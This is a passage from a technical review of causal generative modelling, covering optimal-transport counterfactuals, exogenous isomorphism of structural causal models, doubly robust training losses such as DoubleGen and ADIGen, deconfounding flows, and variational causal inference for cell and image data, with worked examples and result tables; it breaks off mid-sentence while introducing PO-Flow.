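De Lara and Ganassali also prove that the composition of two convex-gradient maps need not be a convex-gradient map. Suppose that under a second drug the two measurements are independent, blood pressure has a standard deviation of 2, and heart rate has a standard deviation of 1. The convex gradient from no drug to the second drug sends our patient to $(2, 0)$. Going through the first drug, with a convex gradient at each step, sends her to $(1.97, -0.16)$. An SCM with invertible mechanisms gives the same result by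 both routes, because it computes every outcome from the same patient noise. Choosing the convex-gradient map separately for each pair of treatments therefore does not in general correspond to any such SCM.

### Dynamic optimal transport

One way around this problem is to use optimal transport for the mechanisms themselves, mapping a single noise distribution to the outcomes under each treatment. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) does this with flow matching. Many velocity fields carry the noise to the same data distribution, and dynamic optimal transport picks the one with the smallest squared speed, averaged over all points and times.

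Their central lemma assumes that the noise has as many dimensions as the outcome and is independent of the outcome's direct causes. It also assumes that the noise and the outcomes have densities that are positive and bounded on bounded convex regions. Under these conditions, the completed flow is the gradient of a convex function, is invertible except on a set of probability zero, and is the only such map from the noise distribution to the outcome distribution. Abduction always returns to the same noise distribution, so changing the treatment in several steps gives the same counterfactual as changing it all at once.

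The lemma gives one answer for each noise distribution, but we don't observe the noise. In the blood-pressure example, standard normal noise gives $(0.89, 0.45)$. If the first noise coordinate has twice the spread of the second, the same method gives $(0.96, 0.59)$ and also fits the data perfectly.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of noise distribution affects the counterfactuals. They use a uniform distribution on a cube, arguing that the choice is essentially arbitrary because an invertible map can turn any smooth noise distribution into any other. But such a map doesn't guarantee the same counterfactuals, because the same relabelling of the noise has to work for every treatment. Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) show in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* that optimal-transport counterfactuals in general depend on the noise distribution, while triangular ones do not.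 This is because composing two triangular monotone maps gives another triangular monotone map, whereas composing two gradients of convex functions usually doesn't give the gradient of a convex function.

For the same reason, "rank preservation" is a weaker property for vectors than for single numbers. The counterfactual map applies the inverse of one convex gradient and then a second convex gradient, and the combination can turn the direction from one unit to another by more than 90 degrees. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the map is monotone under a measure of angle that varies from point to point, and note that ordinary monotonicity needs a further condition.

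They approximate optimal transport during training by drawing a batch of noise values and a batch of data points and pairing them to minimise the total squared distance. If the batch mixes treated and untreated units, and treated outcomes are larger, treated units tend to receive larger noise values. The noise then carries information about the treatment, but abduction relies on the two being independent. They therefore pair noise values with data points separately within each group of units that share the same values of the direct causes.

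They tested the method on a version of the ellipse task in which the angle is random and therefore unconfounded. In this setting, the flow used by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, which had no monotonicity constraint, had an error of 607%.

| Model | Error with 2 flow steps | Error with 50 flow steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | 33.6% | 2.3% |
| Flow with optimal-transport pairing | 1.1% | 0.8% |

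Pairing across different angles raised the error to 47%. The optimal-transport flow was also more stable over 20 rounds of changing the angle and changing it back, with an average error of 1.0 compared with 39.4 for ordinary flow matching.

The ordinary flow came within 2.3% without a theorem to guarantee it, so the task is fairly forgiving. The true mechanism multiplies each coordinate by a positive number that depends on the angle, so changing the angle stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately. This is exactly the case in which the triangular map and the direct optimal-transport map agree. Success on this task is weak evidence about cases in which they differ.

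The true counterfactuals are unknown for chest X-rays, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used predictors to check the edits. When the model changed a patient's recorded race, the race predictor's AUC was within 0.05 percentage points of its value on real images, compared with a gap of 8.6 points for the earlier hierarchical autoencoder. Age edits were worse than the autoencoder's, raising the age predictor's average error by 0.84 years compared with 0.45 years for the autoencoder. An otherwise identical flow without the optimal-transport pairing did slightly better on disease edits and worse on race edits. The researchers suggest that some hidden confounding may remain, or that batches of 64 images are too small to approximate optimal transport well. They also warn that such scores are not evidence that the model has identified the counterfactual.

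### Agreement on every counterfactual question

Most of these results concern one mechanism and one outcome. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) ask when two complete SCMs give the same answer to every counterfactual question, including those that involve several variables and several interventions at once.

Two SCMs are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order, in which causes come before their effects, and if relabelling each variable's noise turns one model into the other. Formally, each variable $i$ has an invertible function $h_i$ such that

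$$f_i^{(2)}\big(v, h_i(u_i)\big) = f_i^{(1)}(v, u_i)$$

for all values $v$ of the observed variables and almost all noise values $u_i$. Together the functions $h_i$ must also turn the first model's noise distribution into the second's. For example, the tutoring equation $Y := 50 + 10\,T + U$ is isomorphic to $Y := 50 + 10\,T - 5W$ with $W = -U/5$. The pupil who scored 47 has $U = -3$ in one model and $W = 0.6$ in the other, and both give her 57 with tutoring.

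Chen and Du prove that exogenously isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual, even if their noise distributions differ. This is helpful because the noise distribution cannot be learned from any data.

They then give conditions under which all the models that fit the data are isomorphic. The researcher must know a causal order, the noise terms must be independent, and the observed distribution must have a positive density. Each mechanism must also be triangular and monotone in its own noise, and whether each coordinate increases or decreases with the noise must not depend on the values of the direct causes.

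If every variable is a single number, the last condition only requires each one to always rise or always fall as its own noise increases. The causal order then gives the coordinate order that a triangular map needs. In the blood-pressure example, the answer is $(1, 0.8)$ if blood pressure affects heart rate and $(0.6, 0)$ if heart rate affects blood pressure. Pixels have no causal order, so a triangular model of an image has to use an arbitrary one.

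In one experiment, Chen and Du used 50 random models with three to eight variables and known counterfactuals. A continuous-time flow that met all the conditions had an average error of 0.46. The error rose to 0.79 with the causal order reversed, 0.67 without the triangular form, and 0.53 with dependent noise. The true mechanisms were triangular and monotone, so the experiment confirms that the conditions matter for such mechanisms but can't show how often real mechanisms meet them.

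### Does nature take the cheapest route?

The theorems on optimal transport show that, given the noise distribution, only one mechanism in a class fits the data. They don't give a reason to think that the real mechanism belongs to that class. A drug acts through receptors and organs, and nothing in that process minimises the squared distance between a patient's measurements with and without the drug. De Lara and Ganassali question the default use of optimal transport to match two distributions, and propose asking instead which causal assumptions would justify a given map.

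The counterfactual from optimal transport depends on the units of measurement, even though they have no bearing on what would have happened to the patient. Suppose we record blood pressure in units half as large, so that every value doubles, and again use optimal transport from standard normal noise. Converted back to the old units, our patient's counterfactual moves from $(0.89, 0.45)$ to $(0.96, 0.59)$. As the blood-pressure unit shrinks, the counterfactual approaches $(1, 0.8)$, and as the unit grows, the counterfactual approaches $(0.6, 0)$. These limits are the two triangular answers. The triangular map for a given order does not depend on the units, because changing a coordinate's units leaves every rank the same, but the order must be justified.

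Optimal transport is still a reasonable choice for some purposes, such as image editing, where the user may want to change each unit as little as possible, in a defined sense. Medical or legal questions about a particular person need more caution, because the counterfactual is unique only under an assumption chosen largely for its mathematical convenience. The same caution applies to other flow models that compute individual counterfactuals, including that of Wu and colleagues.

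Data can sometimes test the assumption that a drug leaves the noise alone. Suppose that, without the drug, smokers tend to have high blood pressure and an average heart rate. If the drug leaves the noise alone, treated smokers will also tend to have high blood pressure. If it rotates the noise by 90 degrees, they will tend to have a high heart rate instead, even though treated patients as a whole look the same in both cases. Detecting a drug that swaps high heart rates for low ones would take a covariate related to heart rate, since smokers' heart rates are average to begin with.

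Braun and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that the covariates are related to the outcome only through the noise, and that the treatment is independent of the noise given the covariates. The counterfactual maps that fit the data are then exactly the true map combined with any transformation that leaves the outcome distribution of every covariate group unchanged. If the covariates are independent of the noise and the outcome has two or more dimensions, these transformations can send a unit's counterfactual anywhere. If the groups differ enough, only the true map fits the data. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had already found this condition, and Braun and colleagues extend it to treatments with a limited number of options.

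The theorem leads to a test of any proposed mechanism. The researcher inverts the mechanism to find each patient's implied noise, then checks whether treated and untreated patients in the same covariate group have the same noise distribution. Braun and colleagues applied the test to a randomised HIV trial that compared 532 patients on one drug with 522 on a combination of two. The outcome was a pair of immune cell counts after 20 weeks. The covariates were the same counts before treatment, and they divided the patients into nine groups.

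The test did not reject the triangular map in either order ($p = 0.92$ and $0.85$) or optimal transport from normal noise ($p = 0.90$). It did reject a version of the optimal-transport map with one noise coordinate reversed for the combination group ($p < 10^{-140}$), although that version matches the overall distributions just as well. The test also clearly rejected rotations of the noise by 30 degrees or more, but it could not detect rotations of up to 10 degrees.

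The trial data therefore rule out large errors in the pairing but are not enough to decide between triangular maps and optimal transport. That choice matters less here than in the blood-pressure example, because the two kinds of map gave predictions that differed by a median of only 0.15 standard deviations. The result also depends on the assumption that the earlier cell counts affect the later ones only through the patient's underlying immune state. If they also affect the later counts directly, a wrong map can pass the test.

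## Can outcomes under an intervention be generated without a full causal model?

Outcomes under an intervention can be generated without a full causal model when the goal is a distribution of outcomes rather than an individual's outcome. The assumptions in the previous section fixed the pairing between a unit's outcomes under different treatments, but the distribution of outcomes if everyone were treated doesn't depend on that pairing. The adjustment formula gives this distribution under weak ignorability, overlap and consistency, which can all be stated without equations, noise terms or a causal graph.

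Nobody has a sample from the distribution the generator should learn. In the hospital example, 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with half of all patients.

### Iterative, joint and direct generation

Luedtke and Fukumizu sort existing methods into iterative, joint and direct. Iterative methods go through the variables in causal order, as deep SCMs do. They draw the covariates, set the treatment and then draw the outcome, so errors in the covariates carry over into the outcome. Joint methods avoid this by drawing covariates and outcome in one pass, but they still have to learn the covariates even when only the outcome matters. Direct methods generate the outcome alone.

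Direct generation only requires the researcher to divide the variables into covariates, treatment and outcome. In the smiling-celebrity task, the covariates are 31 attributes such as hair colour and lipstick. To use a causal graph, the researcher would also have to specify the causal relationship, if any, between the attributes in each of the 465 pairs.

Choosing which attributes to adjust for still takes causal judgement. The photographs came with 39 labelled attributes besides smiling, and Luedtke and Fukumizu dropped eight, including open mouths and rosy cheeks, because smiling could cause them. Adjusting for open mouths would have kept them as common as they are now, although more mouths would be open if everyone smiled. Luedtke and Fukumizu kept "narrow eyes" and "double chin", which a smile can also produce, so the generated faces may have too few of both. The method also assumes that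 nothing outside the 31 remaining attributes affects both the smile and the look of the picture. The occasion probably does, since a publicity portrait and a candid street photograph differ in lighting as well as expression.

### A training loss with a correction built in

A generator is trained by minimising the average of a loss $\ell(\theta, y)$, which measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ fits the data point $y$. For a diffusion model, the loss is the error in removing noise added to $y$, and for a language model it is the negative log-probability of the tokens in $y$. Any method that can average this loss over the right population can therefore train a generator.

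One method is inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each treated patient's loss $1/e(x)$ times, where $e(x)$ is the probability of treatment given covariates $x$. *Counterfactual Generative Models for Time-Varying Treatments* (2023) uses it alone for sequences of treatments, on the grounds that an outcome model is hard to learn when outcomes have many dimensions. The weights can become large. For example, a patient with a 50% chance of the relevant treatment at each of five visits counts 32 times. The alternative is imputation, which fits an outcome model, draws a treated outcome from it for every patient, and trains the generator on those draws, so the generator reproduces the outcome model's mistakes.

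Luedtke and Fukumizu's method, DoubleGen, combines the two. A patient with covariates $x$, treatment $a$ and outcome $y$ contributes

$$\ell(\theta, \hat y) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a = 1\}}{\hat e(x)}\,\big[\ell(\theta, y) - \ell(\theta, \hat y)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is a treated outcome drawn from the outcome model for someone with covariates $x$, and $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated propensity. The term $\ell(\theta, \hat y)$ counts for every patient, treated or not. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a=1\}$ switches the rest on for treated patients only. The bracket is the difference between the loss on the patient's real outcome and the loss on the imputed one, and dividing by the propensity makes her stand in for similar patients who went untreated.

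When the propensities are right, the imputed outcomes cancel on average, however poor they are. A treated mild patient has a propensity of 0.2, so her real outcome has weight 5 and her imputed outcome has weight $1 - 5 = -4$. The 100 treated mild patients together put a weight of 500 on real outcomes and $-400$ on imputed ones, and the 400 untreated mild patients put 400 on imputed ones. This leaves 500 mild patients' worth of real outcomes. If instead the propensities are wrong but the outcome model is right, real and imputed outcomes have the same distribution. Each patient's weights add up to 1 whatever the propensity, so the wrong propensities introduce no bias.

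The same arithmetic works for the hospital's recovery rate, with recovery in place of the loss. The table deliberately spoils one model or both:

| Outcome model | Propensities | Average prediction | Correction from treated patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | Correct | 60% | +10 points | 70% |
| Correct | 50% for everyone | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| 60% for everyone | 50% for everyone | 60% | −2 points | 58% |

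In the top row, the weighted treated patients include 700 recoveries, while the outcome model predicts 600. The extra 100 recoveries per 1,000 patients add the missing 10 percentage points. In the bottom row, 290 of the 500 treated patients recovered, while the model predicts 300. Each patient counts twice, so the correction lowers the estimate by 2 points when it should raise it. The result is 58%, the same as a generator trained only on treated patients would give.

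The bias for a group of patients is a product of two errors,

$$\Big(1 - \frac{e(x)}{\hat e(x)}\Big)\big(\hat m(x) - m(x)\big),$$

where $m(x)$ is the true recovery rate under treatment and $\hat m(x)$ the predicted one. In the bottom row it is $-6$ points for severe patients and $-18$ for mild ones, an average of $-12$. When both models are nearly right, the product is much smaller than either error.

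Weighting, imputation and their combination all fail when there is a hidden confounder. If doctors had favoured robust-looking mild patients without recording it, as in the earlier variant of the example, the true figure would be 62%, but all three methods would still return 70%, even if both models were estimated perfectly from the records. Iterative and joint generation would fail in the same way if they used only the recorded covariates.

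DoubleGen fits the two auxiliary models on one half of the data, evaluates the loss on the other half, and then swaps the halves, so that it never judges a model on the patients it learned from. With probability at least $1 - e^{-s}$, the trained network's excess loss is at most a constant times

$$\text{approximation error} + \delta_n^2 + \frac{s}{n} + \|\hat\alpha - \alpha\|^2\, d(\hat\psi)^2 .$$

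The approximation error is the excess loss of the best network in the chosen class. The term $\delta_n^2$ grows with the size of that class and shrinks with the sample size $n$. The last term is the product of the squared errors of the estimated inverse propensities $\hat\alpha$ and the outcome model $\hat\psi$. If each error is about 0.1 with 10,000 patients, this product is about 0.0001, or $1/n$, which is no larger than the other terms. Under further conditions, DoubleGen learns as fast as a method given $n$ outcomes from the true interventional distribution. The bound requires the inverse propensities to stay below a fixed number, so it weakens as overlap worsens.

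Melnychuk and Feuerriegel apply the same correction to outcomes given covariates, and let the generator take only some of the covariates as input, for instance to leave out a sensitive one. The covariates used to remove confounding can therefore differ from those the output depends on. The correction also matters when the network is too simple to fit every group. A network that could not use severity would converge to 58% if trained only on treated patients, and to 70% with the corrected loss.

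### Smiling celebrities and product reviews

For the celebrity task, Luedtke and Fukumizu trained diffusion models on 162,770 photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Their outcome model, which was not a neural network, took a set of attributes, found the 200 smiling faces with the most similar attributes, and returned one at random. This is an easy way to avoid the difficulty of learning an outcome model for images.

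They then deliberately made the auxiliary models wrong. The wrong outcome model drew only on dark-haired faces, and the wrong propensity model cut the weights of lighter-haired faces to a quarter. The table gives the Fréchet distance between generated and real faces, computed on features from a face-recognition network. Lower is better, and a diffusion model trained only on the smiling photographs scores 1.

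| Auxiliary models | Imputation only | Weighting only | DoubleGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Outcome model wrong | 1.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Propensities wrong | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Both wrong | 1.90 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

When both models are correct, the three methods perform almost equally. DoubleGen's advantage is that it stays near 0.86 when either model is wrong. DoubleGen's faces also covered more of the variety in the real faces than those of the model trained only on smiling photographs (recall of 0.74 against 0.65), but with slightly lower precision (0.35 against 0.38).

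The pattern is less consistent with features from a general-purpose image network. With wrong propensities, DoubleGen scored 0.99 and weighting scored 0.92. With both models wrong, DoubleGen scored 1.28, which was worse than ignoring confounding. Double robustness guarantees the right distribution given enough data, but not the best score in every experiment.

Luedtke and Fukumizu had no test photographs from a world in which everyone smiles, so they approximated them by reweighting held-out photographs. The reweighting used the same 31 attributes and the same kinds of auxiliary model as the training. A confounder missing from those attributes would bias both the training and the test, so the bias would not show up in the scores.

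In a second experiment, on a collection of about 570 million Amazon reviews, they avoided this problem by inventing the treatment. They assigned it to each review with a known probability that depended on 38 product features, such as category and title length. Treated reviews kept their own text, which came from a verified purchase, and the rest received the text of a randomly chosen unverified review. The correct target was therefore the distribution of verified reviews, which the researchers had. Only 3.5% of reviews were treated, and the researchers capped the weights at 1,000.

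Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on the corrected loss. On MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match and has a maximum of 1, DoubleGen scored 0.83, weighting 0.82 and imputation 0.81. An uncorrected model, trained only on treated reviews, scored 0.72. It wrote too few reviews about books because books were unlikely to receive the treatment. Weighting reproduced the star ratings best, with an average error of 0.005 stars, compared with 0.017 for DoubleGen and 0.036 for the uncorrected model.

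Confounding was mild in this experiment, and the spoiled models were not very wrong. DoubleGen still scored 0.82 when both were spoiled, so the reviews test the correction for confounding better than they test double robustness. The experiment does show that the loss works for text without a causal model of how words depend on each other. Each output is a new review from the treated population rather than a rewrite of an existing one.

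### Starting from observed outcomes instead of noise

DoubleGen builds every image from random noise, while the deconfounding flow of Dance and colleagues starts from an outcome observed under the treatment and learns how to alter it. The observed and target distributions mix the same groups in different proportions. In the hospital example, 80% of treated patients are severe cases and 20% are mild, while the target distribution is half severe and half mild.

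Moving from the treated mixture to the target mixture multiplies each group's share by $P(A=1)/e(x)$, which is 0.625 for severe patients and 2.5 for mild ones. Any outcome is therefore between 0.625 and 2.5 times as likely in the target as among treated patients. By the same reasoning, their theorem on shared support shows that if propensities stay above some fixed positive number, the same outcomes are possible under both distributions, and an average that is finite under one is finite under the other.

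The deconfounding flow starts with the right clusters and tails, an advantage over a flow that starts from a Gaussian. A continuous map cannot split one connected cloud of points into separate clusters, and a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot produce heavier tails than those of the starting distribution.

Their theorem on displacement limits how far outcomes have to move. Suppose that the outcome distribution shifts by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the covariates, and that observed outcomes have a density. The optimal-transport map $f$ from observed outcomes to the target then satisfies

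$$\sqrt{E\|f(Y) - Y\|^2} \ \le\ L \cdot W_2\big(P_X,\, P_{X \mid A=a}\big),$$

where the average is over observed outcomes under treatment $a$, and $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance needed to turn one covariate distribution into the other. If treated patients are on average 10 years older than the population, with the same spread of ages, and blood pressure shifts by at most 0.5 units per year of age, the map moves blood pressures by at most 5 units in root mean square. With no confounding it moves nothing.

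Some features aren't affected by the confounders, such as a digit's shape when the confounder is its colour. These features have the same distribution before and after the intervention, and a further theorem shows that, under an additional condition, some flow leaves them unchanged in every image. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this flow. To encourage small edits, Dance and colleagues pair observed and target outcomes by approximate optimal transport within each training batch.

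Training uses a doubly robust loss like DoubleGen's, but the correction has extra terms because the starting distribution comes from the data. These terms cancel if the observed outcomes that represent the starting distribution come from the half of the data used to compute the loss.

On data about 401(k) retirement plans, with synthetic outcomes that fell into separate clusters, the deconfounding flow's average error in the cumulative distribution was 0.04, compared with 0.07 for a DoubleGen model that also used flow matching. The CelebA experiment used a set of about 20,000 photographs in which hair colour and sex were strongly associated. For one of the sexes, the distance to the target images was 0.149 for images generated by a flow from noise, 0.059 for the unchanged observed photographs, and 0.035 for the deconfounding flow's outputs. Much of the deconfounding flow's advantage over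 the flow from noise therefore comes from starting with real photographs. Its outputs are also edited versions of training images, which may not suit someone who wants new faces.

Dance and colleagues avoid calling their samples unit-level counterfactuals because of the untestable assumptions mentioned earlier, and the construction gives another reason not to. The flow starts from a person's outcome under treatment $a$ and ends in the distribution of outcomes under the same treatment, but by consistency the person's own outcome under $a$ is the one already recorded. To raise the hospital's recovery rate from 58% to 70%, any such transport must turn at least 60 of the 500 treated patients from failures into recoveries, although those 60 took the drug and did not recover.

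### Learned pairings, sampling steps and error rates

A deconfounding flow must learn its loss and its pairing from data, then follow the learned velocities in a limited number of steps. *Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching* (Guan, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses the errors from all of these together. Its version of the flow adds slight Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to the data and fresh noise at each sampling step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution right.

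They give an example to show why the fresh noise helps. In it, the average distance between paired outcomes can be as small as one likes, yet a sampler without fresh noise has an infinite error in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. With fresh noise and exact velocities, the KL error after steps of size $h$ is at most of order

$$\frac{D_5}{\sigma}\,\big(r + r^2\big), \qquad r = \frac{h\,d\,D_5}{\sigma},$$

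where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $D_5$ measures the distance between paired outcomes (the fifth root of the average fifth power). When the steps are small, halving the distances cuts this bound to about a quarter, which is a precise reason to prefer short pairings. For a fixed $D_5$, blur and accuracy, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $d$, where earlier bounds for comparable samplers grew with its square.

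The rates for learning the velocities are much slower. Part of the bound on the squared error shrinks like $n^{-2/(d+5)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $d$ is the dimension of the outcome. With 20,000 observations, that factor is about 0.06 for two-dimensional outcomes and 0.99 for a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 2,352 dimensions. The guarantee for the whole procedure is weaker still. Even in two dimensions, halving the target error multiplies the sufficient sample size by about 50 trillion. These are worst-case upper bounds that exploit no special structure in images, and the experiments did far better, so the bounds are of little use for deciding how much data to collect.

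The bound also shows that learning the pairing weakens double robustness. As in DoubleGen, the bound contains the product of the propensity error and the outcome-model error. But the method learns the pairing from target samples generated by the outcome model, and the error in those samples adds a separate term that remains even when the propensities are correct. A pairing rule fixed without the outcome model would avoid this term. Dance and colleagues similarly limit their efficiency guarantee to random pairing.

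Guan and colleagues coloured images of the digits 1 and 6 so that the observed 6s had too much red. The largest gap between the cumulative colour distributions of the generated 6s and the target fell from 0.266 to 0.079 over 50 steps. On pictures of ankle boots, the gap fell from 0.260 to 0.063. Fresh noise improved the images at some settings, but it gave no clear gain on the boots with the larger of the two blurs.

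They also found that the pseudocode in the first version of Dance and colleagues' paper averages the imputed losses over treated patients, while the formula in the paper's text averages over all patients. They suggest this may be only a typo. In the hospital example, the pseudocode would return 58% even with a perfect outcome model, so anyone implementing the method should use the formula in the text.

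### Doses, environments and interacting objects

The methods so far mostly deal with a treatment that people either receive or don't. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends DoubleGen to treatments with many values, including doses and high-dimensional interventions. Its method, ADIGen, uses one model for all of these values.

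For a continuous dose, the probability of receiving exactly 5 mg is zero, so $1/e(x)$ makes no sense. The weight becomes a ratio of densities, namely how often the intervention of interest would give this dose to such a patient, divided by how often doctors gave it. Estimating two densities and dividing them is unstable where the denominator is small. ADIGen learns the weight $\alpha$ directly by a method called Riesz regression, which minimises

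$$E\Big[\alpha(A, X)^2 - 2\int \alpha(a, X)\, \pi(da \mid X)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the intervention of interest. The hospital shows that this gives the familiar answer. If the intervention treats everyone, the part of the objective that concerns mild patients is $0.2\,\alpha^2 - 2\alpha$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 5$, the inverse of their propensity. The calculation never divides by an estimated probability. Luedtke and Fukumizu had already fitted the inverse propensities for the celebrity task in this way, so ADIGen's contribution is to apply the idea to general interventions. It still needs overlap, because no estimation method can supply data on a dose that doctors never gave.

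ADIGen is also designed to work in new settings, such as another hospital. It learns features of the covariates and the treatment, assumes that the outcome distribution given these features is the same in every environment, and penalises a generator that departs from this. This assumption goes beyond ignorability, and it fails if, say, one hospital's patients recover faster because of better nursing that the features don't capture.

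The last extension deals with interference. In a video of colliding balls, changing the speed of one ball affects the others, so the balls can't be separate units. Kim and colleagues treat the whole video as one unit, with the starting frame as the covariates and the list of changes to all the objects as the treatment. This removes the need for a model of how one object affects another, but it requires overlap to hold for combinations of changes. If ten balls each move at one of two speeds, chosen at random, any particular combination appears in one video in 1,024.

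The paper proves error bounds for both versions. These bounds contain the same product of auxiliary-model errors as in DoubleGen, plus a term for the penalty. The main text reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the learned weights work for rare doses or scenes with many objects.

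## Can an individual's counterfactual be learned without a full causal model?

Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so biologists see each cell under only one treatment. One benchmark built from sci-Plex, a dataset of drug tests on cells, has 2,000 gene measurements per cell but only two covariates, the cell's type and the replicate of the experiment. A generator that uses only those covariates gives every lung-cancer cell in a replicate the same distribution of responses, although one may be dividing and another dying, a difference that appears in their gene measurements.

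Several methods therefore take the observed outcome as an input. They need no causal graph of the genes, only a division of the variables into covariates, treatment and outcome. But they must also pair outcomes under different treatments. Their training objectives do not determine this pairing, so it has to come from an assumption about the mechanism or from the design of the network.

### Training without the missing outcome

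Suppose a cell with covariates $X$ received drug $T$ and had outcome $Y$, and let $Y'$ be the outcome it would have had under another drug $T'$. An ordinary conditional generator learns $p(Y \mid X, T)$, the distribution of outcomes among all cells with the same covariates and drug. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) aim to learn $p(Y' \mid Y, X, T, T')$ in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, which also conditions on this cell's observed outcome.

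Their method, variational causal inference (VCI), assumes that each cell has hidden features $Z$ that stay the same when the drug changes. An encoder $q$ estimates these features from the cell's data. A single decoder then turns the code $z$ into two outcomes, a reconstruction under the drug $t$ that the cell received and a constructed outcome $y'$ under the other drug $t'$. For each cell, training maximises

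$$E_{q(z \mid y,t,x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z, t)\big] \;+\; \log \hat p(y' \mid x, t') \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid y, t, x)\,\|\,q(z \mid y', t', x)\big].$$

The expectation rewards the model for reconstructing the recorded outcome.

The middle term rewards a constructed outcome that resembles the real outcomes of cells with the same covariates that received $t'$. This comparison depends on ignorability. If the experimenters had given $t'$ mostly to hardier cells, the model would learn to make every cell look hardy. For the cell data, $\hat p$ is a smoothed version of the recorded outcomes. For images, a discriminator takes its place.

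The divergence compares the code of the recorded outcome with the code the encoder produces from $y'$. Without this term, the decoder could ignore the code whenever the treatment changed and return any typical outcome for $t'$. Without the middle term, the decoder could instead ignore the new treatment, as some deep SCMs do.

The formula comes from a lower bound on the log-probability of the real $Y'$. Because the real $Y'$ is unavailable, training uses the model's own $y'$ instead.

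### Results on cells and digits

VCI was tested on sci-Plex and on a dataset of human T cells in which researchers had activated selected genes. The held-out cells were all those of one category that had received any of the 20 treatments whose effects were hardest to predict. The score is the $R^2$ between the average predicted and average actual gene activity, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A second score uses only the 50 genes that each treatment affected most.

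| Method | sci-Plex, all genes | sci-Plex, 50 genes | T cells, all genes | T cells, 50 genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.740 | 0.421 | 0.804 | 0.448 |
| CPA, an earlier method for such data | 0.836 | 0.474 | 0.876 | 0.549 |
| VCI | 0.832 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.658 |

VCI clearly leads on the most affected genes in T cells and is close to CPA elsewhere. But the score compares averages, so randomly shuffling VCI's predictions among cells of the same type would not change it. The score therefore can't show whether a prediction belongs to the right cell.

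A doubly robust correction can also adjust the estimated average without changing the individual predictions. Adding one to VCI's estimates for the T cells raised $R^2$ on the most affected genes from 0.74 to 0.92 for treatments that the training data covered. The held-out combinations had no recorded outcomes to use for the correction.

Counterfactual predictions can be tested on individual handwritten digits because a formula can make a digit thicker or brighter, which gives the true counterfactual image. On a random mix of such changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1, VCI's average squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0139 for the best earlier model, the hierarchical autoencoder with counterfactual training. VCI without the divergence term reached 0.0047 but became unstable in long training runs. Its discriminator had not been trained on, for example, a given digit in a given style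 at an extreme brightness, so the generator learned to produce nonsensical images that the discriminator classified as real.

### Two pairings with the same score

The digit results show that VCI can find the right counterfactual, but its objective does not guarantee this. In Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's two coin-flip models, treated outcomes are $U$, and untreated outcomes are $U - 1$ in one model and $-U$ in the other. Suppose two networks have each learned one of these models, and both are given an untreated unit with an outcome of $-0.3$.

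| | Network that learned $U - 1$ | Network that learned $-U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the unit | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reconstructed outcome | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Constructed outcome with treatment | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Density of real treated outcomes there | 1 | 1 |
| Code for the constructed outcome | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both networks reconstruct the outcome perfectly and recover the code they started with, and the outcomes they construct are equally likely among treated units. All three terms are therefore equal for every unit. A discriminator can't separate the networks either, because over all untreated units each produces treated outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The random noise that VCI adds to its codes doesn't separate them, because the noise is symmetric and one network's untreated codes are a mirror image of the other's.

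Wu, McConnell and Iriondo prove that their objective separates the code from the treatment, meaning that the encoder recovers the same code from a unit's outcome whichever treatment the unit received. One version of this result assumes that training uses each unit's real outcomes under both treatments. Such pairs would show that the network that learned $-U$ is wrong if the true model is $U - 1$. The unit's real outcomes would then be $-0.3$ and $0.7$, which the network encodes as 0.3 and 0.7, and the divergence term penalises the difference between these codes.

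The version for real datasets has no such pairs. It guarantees only that the encoder recovers the same code from outcomes generated by the model's own decoder. The network that learned $-U$ meets this standard but misses the unit's true counterfactual by 0.4. The paper measures the same kind of agreement, and the gap between codes was about 3,980 without the divergence term and 0.84 with a small weight on it.

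The network's design probably explains why VCI did so well on digits. Thickness and brightness vary continuously, and one decoder handles every value. At the digit's original brightness, the decoder has to return the original image, and if it is smooth and invertible, it can't jump from there to a reversed pairing as the brightness changes. It could still rotate the noise gradually, so the design favors the right pairing but doesn't guarantee it. A yes-or-no treatment has no intermediate values to keep the decoder on the right pairing.

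GANITE, a 2018 method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, was an earlier attempt. One network fills in each unit's missing outcome from its covariates, treatment and recorded outcome, and a discriminator is trained to identify which of the two outcomes was recorded. In the coin-flip example the discriminator can't do this, whether the pair is $(-0.3, 0.7)$ or $(-0.3, 0.3)$, because treated and untreated units lead to the same pairs. A second network then learns from the completed data to predict effects from covariates alone, so the "individualized" effects in GANITE's title are the same for any two people with the same covariates, even if their treatments or recorded outcomes differed.

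### Encoding under one treatment, decoding under another

PO-Flow avoids the coin-flip tie through its architecture. The method comes from a different team, Wu and colleagues (here Dongze Wu, Inouye and Xie). A flow $\Phi$, conditioned on covariates and treatment, carries outcomes to normally distributed noise. For a unit with covariates $x$, treatment $a$ and outcome $y$, the prediction under the other treatment is

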